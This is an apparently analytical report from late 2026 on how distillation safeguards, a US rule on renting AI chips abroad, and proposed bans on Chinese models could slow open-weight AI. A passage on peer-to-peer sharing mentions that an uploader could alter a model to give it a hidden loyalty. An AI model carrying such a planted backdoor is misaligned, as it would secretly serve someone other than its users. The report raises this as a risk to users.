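On Reuters' account, safeguards helped cause Z.ai to miss its November date for the model. A US rule restricting the advanced chips Chinese companies can rent abroad took effect on 19 November, but it can't explain much of that delay. It had been in force for about a week when Reuters reported, and companies already renting out such chips had 90 days to get a licence. Z.ai's suppliers could have pulled back early, but Reuters' source connects the rule to a possible further delay. Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end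 of the year, and the chip restrictions could push that into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

The timing fits, because developers use most distilled data in post-training, near the end of a model's development. A shortage in September and October would therefore affect a model due in November. Anthropic tightened its defences with a new model in September and announced the large fall in October.

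But the evidence comes from one anonymous person who said "partly", and GLM-5.5 could have been late for other reasons. It has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and more can go wrong in a larger training run. It is also above the size limit in China's draft export rules, though DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the interim registration within days. And someone at Z.ai might prefer to blame American safeguards rather than the company's own engineering.

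Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same week, which supports the sceptics. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion weights and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If the claim is true, Z.ai made progress without its planned flagship. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence. Moonshot launched it less than two weeks after Anthropic's October announcement, so the company had probably collected most of the data before the defences improved.

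A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed that company too. As data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models. This is what Lambert and Xu would expect, and it means that defences at two companies aren't enough to cut off distillation. It also suggests that Moonshot wanted to keep distilling enough to switch to models it had not chosen before.

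The delay is modest evidence against the view that distillation hardly matters. It gives little support to Kratsios' stronger prediction, because a model that arrives months late is still an advance. Alibaba's releases in 2027 could provide better evidence. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation than it accuses any other company of, and Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it should depend less than Moonshot on chips abroad. Safeguards are the more likely cause if Alibaba's releases also slow down, and the chip rule is more likely if only developers that rent chips overseas fall behind.

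### Bills to punish distillation

Anthropic can ban accounts, but it has little power over a company in Beijing. Members of Congress have proposed government penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the main bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), on 15 April.

The bill would punish a "model extraction attack", which it defines as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's abilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid using the outputs for training. Officials could infer this purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, or from how closely their timing matches another model's development. The bill exempts training that the owner permits and covers only closed models with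 American owners.

The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that have carried out such attacks, and would publish their names. Within 210 days, a committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add companies that continued or started such attacks to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply companies on this list, which can cut those companies off from chips and other technology. The president could also freeze the property of companies that the State Department identified.

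The bill's title and its supporters' arguments are mostly about China, but its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person, wherever they are, who attempts an extraction attack on an American closed model. A French or Emirati developer that trained an open model on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms could therefore end up on the public list. Because breaking the terms of service is enough, closed developers, by writing those terms, would help decide what the government can punish.

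The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill, which may have changed some of these details, and approved it by 43 votes to 0 in April. Later that month, neither chamber had yet passed it, according to the tracking site The Lobby News. On 30 June the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still arguing for the bill. It says Chinese companies can get around the controls on chips by distilling American models instead of training their own, and that the bill would close this loophole.

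Kratsios signed a White House memorandum on distillation the day after the committee's vote, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lawfare's commentators doubted the White House plan would frighten Chinese developers. A second, gentler bill, with sponsors from both parties in the House and the Senate, would let AI developers share more information about attacks and coordinate their responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, an announcement from Rep. George Whitesides' office.

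### The reasons for a cutoff and its effect on the check

Closed developers have a serious security case for stopping distillation. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model it learned from, and that publishing its weights multiplies the risk. Anthropic also says its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. It says Z.ai deliberately targeted American models' hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3. But users can strip the safeguards from any open model, distilled or not, so the security case against distillation is largely the general objection to open weights.

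Closed developers also have a strong property case. They pay for the research, the failed experiments and the chips, and a competitor that gets much of the result for the price of some queries can undercut them. If distillation became easy enough, investors would have less reason to fund frontier models, and distillers would eventually run short of models to learn from. Distillers also broke terms they had accepted, often through fraud, and Anthropic says that some sent their own users' names, email addresses and company data to Claude without telling those users. But Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI and Anthropic arguably trained on pirated books and scraped articles themselves. The practice also extends beyond China. The American developer Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its open model Inkling.

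These reasons may justify the safeguards, but they still let the leading closed developers slow down the open models that are supposed to check them. The developers can do this legally, without anyone's permission, and whenever they choose. Anthropic could tighten its defences for purely protective reasons, and open models would fall just as much further behind as if it wanted to weaken its competitors.

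One closed developer can't cut off distillation alone while others sell models that are nearly as good, as Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests. Open developers therefore benefit when closed ones compete and fail to coordinate. The security argument favours coordination, since a distiller that one company blocks will move to whichever has the weakest defences. If the closed developers all share what they detect and act together, as the second bill would encourage, distillers may have no good closed model left to use.

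A dominant actor can also reserve its best model for itself or selected customers, which Epoch AI lists among the limits of distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Distillation helps open models follow what closed developers sell, but it doesn't directly help them catch up with a model that a company or government uses only internally, which is when people would most need a check on power.

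Open teachers avoid both problems. Nobody can withdraw an open model once developers have its weights, and the weights let them train a student to match the model's full probabilities instead of only copying its text. But the best open teacher in November was Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weaker developers could use it to catch up with Moonshot, while Moonshot would still need a closed model as a better teacher.

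## Limits on the computing power open developers rent

A developer that wants to publish its weights and has good training data still needs a lot of chips. American export rules stop Chinese developers from buying the best ones, so some have rented them in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict these rentals too.

### What developers use the chips for

Training the final model takes only part of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments, such as testing whether a new method still works in a larger model. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from the leaders. Developers need more chips to run the finished model for customers, but those that publish their weights can leave some of that work to other companies that host the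 model.

In Epoch AI's comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so it could make many more attempts to find a better method. If the two Chinese companies spent about the same amount, each had less than a twentieth of Anthropic's budget. The gap with OpenAI was even wider. The comparison leaves out Moonshot and Alibaba, so it doesn't show how far behind the richest open developers were.

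Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the overall computing gap between Chinese and American developers has stayed about the same, and that this is why Chinese models haven't fallen much further behind. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because it is hard to expand chip production quickly in China. The gap could grow, since American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. A company with more chips can also extend its lead by running more copies of its best model to speed up its own research.

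### The US rule on renting chips abroad

In 2023 the US banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The US didn't specify whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and rented their computing power to Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

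The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau writes that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule is therefore meant to slow the development of Chinese models.

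The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out when a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips or servers. All three of these conditions must hold:

1. The supplier knows that the chips are going to a particular foreign data centre. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of how much computing its chips can do.
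3. That access is for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule also applies to data centres in allied countries, but it is not a ban, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Data centres that start doing so later also need one, even for chips they installed years ago.

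The rule covers some obvious workarounds. It still applies when a developer rents through an intermediary, and suppliers are expected to check who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier can clear up the doubt. A Chinese developer also can't avoid the rule by paying a foreign company to do the training, because the rule covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

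Oddly, the text doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because, as the National Law Review explains, those chips have not been exported. A Chinese developer could in principle still rent chips in Virginia, but it would rely on an American company to accept its business and on the government not to close the gap.

The bureau now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company with headquarters in the US. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to The Business Times, citing the Financial Times.

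The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise cloud companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. It had also backed a bill to restrict remote access, apparently because it thought a new law was needed. The bureau now maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A court might disagree, but data centres that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to drop a Chinese customer before any court decides.

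The rule doesn't mention open weights and would treat a Chinese developer of closed models the same way. But it lets the US government influence how quickly the strongest open models improve. If the dominant actor is the US government or a company it protects, people who want to check that actor depend on models whose developers need the government's permission to rent enough chips.

### What a developer can do below the threshold

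A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre passes the threshold with

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

which agrees with the figure of roughly 750 that Reuters reported. With the newer B200, it takes only 334.

At 16 bits per number, the H100's peak is 15,832 / 16 ≈ 990 trillion operations per second. Suppose that a training run manages 40% of the peak. In a day, 758 chips would then do

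758 × 0.4 × (990 × 10^12) × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so one of them would take about 770 days on these chips. A developer that stays under the threshold can still run experiments, do some post-training or serve customers, but it can't train a new flagship model from scratch quickly enough to be useful.

A developer could try to rent slightly less than the limit at each of several sites. However, data centres that share work over a network count as one, even if their only links are digital. Renting at many sites should help with separate experiments, but a single large run would probably link the sites and bring them under the rule.

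### What Moonshot expects

Moonshot, which made the best open model in November, is particularly exposed to the rule. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, at six-month intervals. The same person said Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because capacity available in China couldn't make up the difference. The person estimated that Kimi K4, which would have been due in January 2027 on the old schedule, could slip to around the middle of that year.

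One anonymous source made these forecasts about a week after the rule took effect. The longer interval is a worst case that assumes a complete cutoff, but the bureau may grant some licences, and smaller rentals don't need one. The source may also have wanted to make the damage sound serious, perhaps to argue against the rule or to win Moonshot a larger share of China's own chips. But Moonshot had apparently already begun to lose access. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

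Moonshot published K3.1 Pro after K3, so a year between K3 and K4 wouldn't leave users without a better model for the whole year. If K4 arrives in mid-2027, they will have waited about eight months since K3.1 Pro.

### How slower releases increase the lag

Suppose that an open model is L months behind the frontier when it comes out, and that its successor comes out T months later, also L months behind. In between, the lag grows by one month every month, from L to L + T. The average is halfway between the two:

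average lag = L + T/2, worst lag = L + T.

Suppose each open model is 4 months behind when it is released (L) and a new one comes out every 6 months (T). The lag then averages 7 months and peaks at 10. If T doubles to 12, the average rises to 10 months and the peak to 16. Someone who needs an open model no more than 8 months behind would have one for only 4 months out of every 12, down from 4 out of every 6.

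This calculation favors the slower developer by assuming that its new models still arrive only four months behind the frontier. The frontier moves twice as far between annual releases as between half-yearly ones, so each annual model has to make twice the progress to stay that close. A developer that slowed down because it lost chips would struggle to do that, and every month added to L raises both the average and the worst lag by a month.

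Several developers can soften the effect if they release at different times. Suppose that three of them make equally good models, each with an L of 4 months, and that they initially spread their releases evenly:

| Developers and releases | Average lag (months) | Worst lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One, every 6 months | 7 | 10 |
| One, every 12 months | 10 | 16 |
| Three, each every 6 months, evenly spread | 5 | 6 |
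| Three, but one slows to every 12 months | 5.3 | 8 |
| Three, all slow to every 12 months, evenly spread | 6 | 8 |
| Three, all slow to every 12 months, same date | 10 | 16 |

The average lag rises by a third of a month when only one developer slows down, because the other two usually make up for the delay, and by a full month when all three slow down. If they also release together, perhaps because they all get licences or new chips around the same time, having three developers is no better than having one.

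The more serious problem with a shared rule is that it can increase L, the lag at release, for every developer. If one developer loses its chips and its models get worse, users can switch to a rival whose models are still only four months behind at release. If all three lose chips and L rises to 7 months, users will be 9 months behind on average and 11 at worst, even if the developers space their annual releases evenly. Staggering releases shortens the wait between them but doesn't improve the models.

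The US rule covers every company headquartered in China, though those that own more chips or rent them in China should lose less. Moonshot's rivals were also behind it in November, so even if the rule hadn't affected them, they would have needed time to catch up before they could take its place. American developers can still rent chips freely, but their best open model, Amazon's Ergo, was nearly six months behind in early December.

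### Ways to manage with fewer chips

Chinese developers have made good models with less computing before, and Z.ai's own claim that GLM-5.4 matches much larger models suggests that they could do so again. But a model's size alone doesn't show how much computing its training took.

An efficient design also may not close the gap for long. Epoch AI points out that closed developers can copy open developers' designs, especially when the models are public, and that some improvements save more computing in larger training runs. If both sides use the same design, a tenfold gap in chips is still tenfold. The design could still help open developers keep making useful models during a shortage.

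Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing in Europe, a second person told Reuters. The new rule's threshold for serving Chinese customers applies there too, although data centres can keep receiving chips because Europe is outside the five countries where most shipments now need a licence. Moonshot would have to settle for too little computing to train a flagship model unless its European providers got licences. The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements, which gives European governments a reason to discourage such deals.

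Chinese chips are a more lasting alternative, since Washington can't stop a data centre in China from using chips designed and made there. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. There may not be enough of these chips in the short term, and the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Epoch AI thinks China is more likely to catch up in chip production in the longer term. Catching up would free Chinese developers from the American rule, but those that publish their models partly because they are short of chips would then have less reason to publish.

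## Laws against using or hosting open models

Governments can't delete open models that people have already downloaded, but they can make it illegal to host or use them. As of early December 2026, no US law stopped private individuals from running an open model on their own computers, and no other country appears to have banned this for general-purpose models. The bans that existed applied to governments and their suppliers, but such bans can also affect everyone else by influencing which companies offer a model and how much it costs to use.

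### Rules for developers

A law can require a developer to test a model before publishing it, report accidents afterwards and take the weights off its own website, but the developer can't retrieve copies that other people have already downloaded.

The EU's AI Act is the main law of this kind. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties also apply to open models, though securing a model achieves little once anyone can download its weights.

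The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export rules. The largest Chinese training runs have exceeded the EU's threshold, so the strongest Chinese open models probably count as posing a systemic risk under European law, even though none reaches the Chinese limit. If a developer ignores its duties, the European Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw the model from the European market. Europeans who already had the weights could still run them. A developer can also respond by excluding Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, so Europeans could easily get the weights but weren't allowed to build anything with them.

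The United States has no comparable duties for developers of open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the testing framework that the White House showed AI companies in August covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers submit voluntarily. People familiar with the plan said that open models might have to go through the tests later if they became much more capable.

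Toh and Jain want regulators to decide who may obtain which models, and to keep the most capable ones off public download sites. Such a rule could prevent future releases, but neither regulators nor developers could recall copies already downloaded.

### Hugging Face and other download sites

Download sites are easier to police than their users because the sites are few and have offices, staff and bank accounts. Hugging Face would almost certainly comply with a court order to delete a model. The effect on total distribution is hard to estimate because nobody counts the copies that companies and universities share internally. But Hugging Face is the main public repository, and most people looking for an open model start there.

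Deleting a famous model from the site would do little lasting damage, because many people have saved it. Less popular models are more vulnerable. Toh and Jain write that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them modified versions of a few originals. Someone who adapted a model to a rare language, for example, may have uploaded the only public copy.

Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the site open, since it sells more chips when more people run their own models. In July it had founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same month that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models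 that cost less than American ones, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026).

However, Nvidia depends on the US government much more than an independent Hugging Face would. It needs export licences to sell its best chips in many countries, and both parties in Congress were investigating its sales to China in late 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November during a scandal and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors. If officials asked Nvidia to remove Chinese models from Hugging Face, it might agree without any law or court order, to protect the rest of its business. There is no public evidence that anyone has asked. But for people who worry about the US government as the dominant actor, the problem with the sale is that the main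 library of open models now belongs to a company this government can easily hurt.

Copies on other sites limit the damage. Alibaba runs a large repository called ModelScope, which American courts can't readily order to delete anything. People can also share weights directly through peer-to-peer software such as BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces that users send one another. Each recipient checks the pieces against hashes, short codes that change if a piece changes. No central site stores the file, so a complete copy survives as long as the people sharing it have all the pieces between them. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it on BitTorrent.

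Even the largest open models are small enough to share this way. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes

(1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) / (10^9 bits per second) = 11,200 seconds,

or a little over three hours. At a tenth of that speed it takes about 31 hours.

Peer-to-peer sharing can preserve a model after its official page disappears, but users may not be able to tell whether a copy is genuine. The hashes prove only that a download matches what the first uploader shared, and the uploader could have altered the model, perhaps to give it a hidden loyalty. Users can rule this out if they saved the developer's own hashes before the page disappeared. A hospital or a newspaper probably wouldn't risk using an anonymous copy or break the law to do so.

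### Cloud providers

An order against companies that run open models for customers would have the largest immediate effect, since most users of large models depend on such a company. It would also be easy to enforce, because hosts advertise their models and officials could check most hosts by reading their price lists. American customers could turn to hosts in other countries, unless the government also blocked the payments.

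A cloud company that only rents out machines is harder to regulate, because it doesn't normally know what its customers run. A law could require it to search for banned models by their hashes, but compressing or lightly fine-tuning a model changes its hash, so customers could easily evade the search. Comparing the weights themselves with those of banned models would catch lightly modified copies, but the company would have to read its customers' private files, which they could encrypt.

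In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a milder approach, in which the Commerce Department would set out good practice for how cloud companies security-test the models they run from developers they don't trust (CNAS 2026). This would let the companies keep offering Chinese models while giving customers some protection against hidden flaws.

### Government agencies and their suppliers

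The bans on DeepSeek began with government devices. The Pentagon's IT agency started blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. By 11 February, the states of Texas, New York and Virginia had done the same (Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025)). South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their computers that month.

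These early bans were mainly about DeepSeek's own app and online service, which send whatever users type to servers in China. New York's ban, for example, covers the app on devices and networks that the state manages. A Senate bill, S. 765, similarly defines what agencies must remove as the DeepSeek application and any successor from the company's owner, High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. An agency that ran the published weights on its own server would send nothing to China, and it might not be using the "application" as the bill defines it.

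The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed that gap for one developer. On 24 July 2026, it signed an order, made public in October, telling civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, so a vendor can't avoid it by renaming the model. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and DHS will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

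Most of DHS's reasons don't apply to model weights that an agency runs itself. DHS cites the personal data that DeepSeek collects from account holders and the Chinese government's access to the company's servers. It also warns that the models may contain malware, but the research it cites found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

The order does not ban private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Outside the government, such orders require only contractors and subcontractors to remove a product, according to federal regulations (eCFR). Those companies may struggle to work out what they must do. US intelligence officials issued the first public order of this type in September 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts. The National Law Review then noted that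 contractors could only guess what counted as prohibited "use". A cautious contractor might therefore drop DeepSeek from all its work, including work unrelated to the government.

### Proposals to extend the bans

Several American proposals would extend the restrictions to more developers or more users:

| Proposal | Who it would affect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley's bill (January 2025) | Anyone who imports Chinese AI technology | Not passed |
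| No Adversarial AI Act (June 2025) | Federal agencies | Apparently not passed |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | The Defense Department | Final defence bill due within days |
| China FIREWALL Act (October 2026) | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced in the House |
| House committees' report (November 2026) | Agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Recommendations only |
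| Disclosure plan (November 2026) | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration |

Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in both chambers of Congress (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). It would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism (SecurityWeek, *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*). The China FIREWALL Act would do much the same, which suggests that the earlier bill had stalled. The newer bill would also stop agencies from buying software built on a restricted model (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

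Section 1651 of the defence bill has the widest definition of a forbidden model. According to Zhou, it names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. It also covers "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This could bar some American models, such as Inkling, whose early training data reportedly came partly from Kimi K2.5. Whether that makes Inkling a derivative would depend on how officials interpreted "substantially".

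A Senate committee approved its version of the defence bill in June by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to move it forward in the full Senate failed in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders of both chambers were about to publish a final text, which could still drop section 1651.

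The House report came from two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They want to ban Chinese models from all government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Both will lose their chairmanships in January 2027 because Democrats won the House in November. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse. But the FIREWALL Act has a Democratic sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, so similar bills will probably return.

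### Private companies

In July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, officials looked for ways to discourage US companies from using Chinese AI. They were considering regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also considered placing several Chinese developers on the Entity List.

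Z.ai's experience suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List would not block American access to its technology, although the same summary claims that it would in effect do so. The list restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and someone who downloads published weights supplies nothing to it. Z.ai is already on the list, as House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in the foreword to the chairs' report, yet 29 services offered its GLM-5.3 in November, more than any other model in the ranking.

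Financial sanctions would have more effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". If the Treasury banned dealings with Moonshot, large American hosts could no longer sign the agreement that the company's licence requires. But sanctions may not make it illegal to use weights that somebody had already downloaded for free.

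By mid-November the administration had told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but it had not imposed these sanctions or a general ban on business use. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were discussing whether to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The plan would let companies keep using the models and rely on embarrassment to discourage them.

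A ban on business use would be fairly easy to enforce against large companies, which keep records and have employees who might report them, but models inside other products would be harder to find. The House chairs compare Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace, and argue that models are harder to trace because someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere built a model for its popular Cursor coding tool on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, so a company may depend on Moonshot's work without knowing it. The US government has the same problem. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

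### Private individuals

Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, comes closest to banning private use. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China, which could include downloading a model's weights. People who broke the ban deliberately could go to prison for up to 20 years. Fines could reach $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company.

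The closest proposal outside the United States is a British bill, introduced in 2025, that would make it a crime to possess an image generator made to produce child sexual abuse material. The bill would not affect ordinary open models.

A general ban would be very hard to enforce in people's homes. A model can run on a private machine without an internet connection, and nobody outside can see it is there. Police could check a download site's records, but those show only who obtained a file, often long before it became illegal. They could find the model itself only by searching the machine or through a tip. Small models fit on an ordinary laptop, but owners of the largest models would be somewhat easier to find because few people buy a machine with more than a terabyte of memory.

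A law against using or hosting open models would probably lead to few prosecutions, but that could make it more useful to a government that abuses its power. If thousands of people break a law, officials can choose whom to charge. They could leave hobbyists alone and search the office of a journalist who had used an open model to investigate them. People who want open weights as a check on the government would therefore have the most to fear from the law.

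### The dispute of July 2026

The reports that the White House might restrict Chinese models led to a public argument between AI companies. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. It had 77 signatories early on, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and later more than 200. DHS signed its DeepSeek order the same day the letter was published.

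The best argument in Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is about security. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models they can run and adapt themselves. Closed models can also fail or leak in ways outsiders can't detect, and if the whole economy relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

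Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, which hadn't signed. He denied accusations that the company wanted open models banned to protect its business, and argued that banning businesses from using them would not address the main dangers. One is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. Such a government could train its models in secret and give them only to its army. The other is criminals who use AI to attack computers or make biological weapons, and they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

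Events in South Korea support Amodei's point about criminals. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers since February 2025. The block may have protected the ministries' data, but it couldn't stop criminals from using the model.

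Amodei and the signatories therefore agreed that the government shouldn't ban open models. But the letter asserts that open models help defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted to settle the question with mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This is reasonable, since neither side had much evidence, but the tests could amount to a ban on releasing the most capable open models. A closed developer can pass by showing that its safeguards work. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a careful tester would have to judge the model by what it can do without them. Amodei mentioned research on training methods that might make open models safer, and whether the most capable ones could pass would depend largely on whether that research succeeds.

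The positions mostly match what each company sells. Nvidia sells more chips because of open models, and Databricks, Baseten and Modal, which also signed the letter, earn money by hosting them. DoorDash, another signatory, uses several Chinese models in its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from anything that weakened cheap competitors, including the tighter chip controls and action against distillation that Amodei supported in the reply.

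OpenAI and Google don't fit this pattern, because they signed the letter even though they make their money the same way Anthropic does (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). Signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't oblige anyone to release a model, and it put them on the popular side of the argument. Both also publish some open models. None of these motives shows that a company's argument is wrong. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which counts against the accusation that Anthropic was hiding its interest.

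### How a ban weakens the check without deleting anything

Open model files that have already been released can't be recalled, which is why *Big tech faces an adapt or die predicament with open weight AI*, published by the trade publication ITPro, said during the July dispute that it was too late to restrict open models. But a ban would still weaken them as a check on power, because a model is a check only if people use it, and most of the people who could make good use of it obey the law. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told ITPro that open models particularly attract regulated industries, which care about resilience and compliance. A bank or a power company, for example, would drop a banned model at once.

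Even a partial ban can make a model more expensive for users it doesn't cover, because they share the cost of hosting it. In an invented example, a host pays $30,000 a month for a machine that runs a large open model, and 300 customers share it. Each has to pay at least $100 a month to cover the cost. If a law drives away 270 of them because they work for the government or fear that they might one day, the other 30 have to pay at least $1,000 each. The host will more likely shut the service down. The remaining customers may still be legally allowed to use the model, but few could afford their own machine.

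The model would also stop improving. Companies that use an open model pay programmers to make it faster, adapt it to particular jobs and look for security flaws, but they do less of this when they expect a ban. Zhou thinks the existing procurement rules may already discourage companies that work for federal agencies or in regulated industries. Developers such as Moonshot and Meta would also lose any fees that large hosts pay them, which would leave them with less money for the next model and less reason to publish its weights.

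A full American ban on Chinese models would set back people who obeyed it by roughly 11 to 14 points on the November scores, even if they switched to Amazon's Ergo. Criminals and foreign armies could still use Moonshot's stronger model, so the danger from open models would remain almost the same. American businesses, newspapers and state governments would depend more on a few closed developers.

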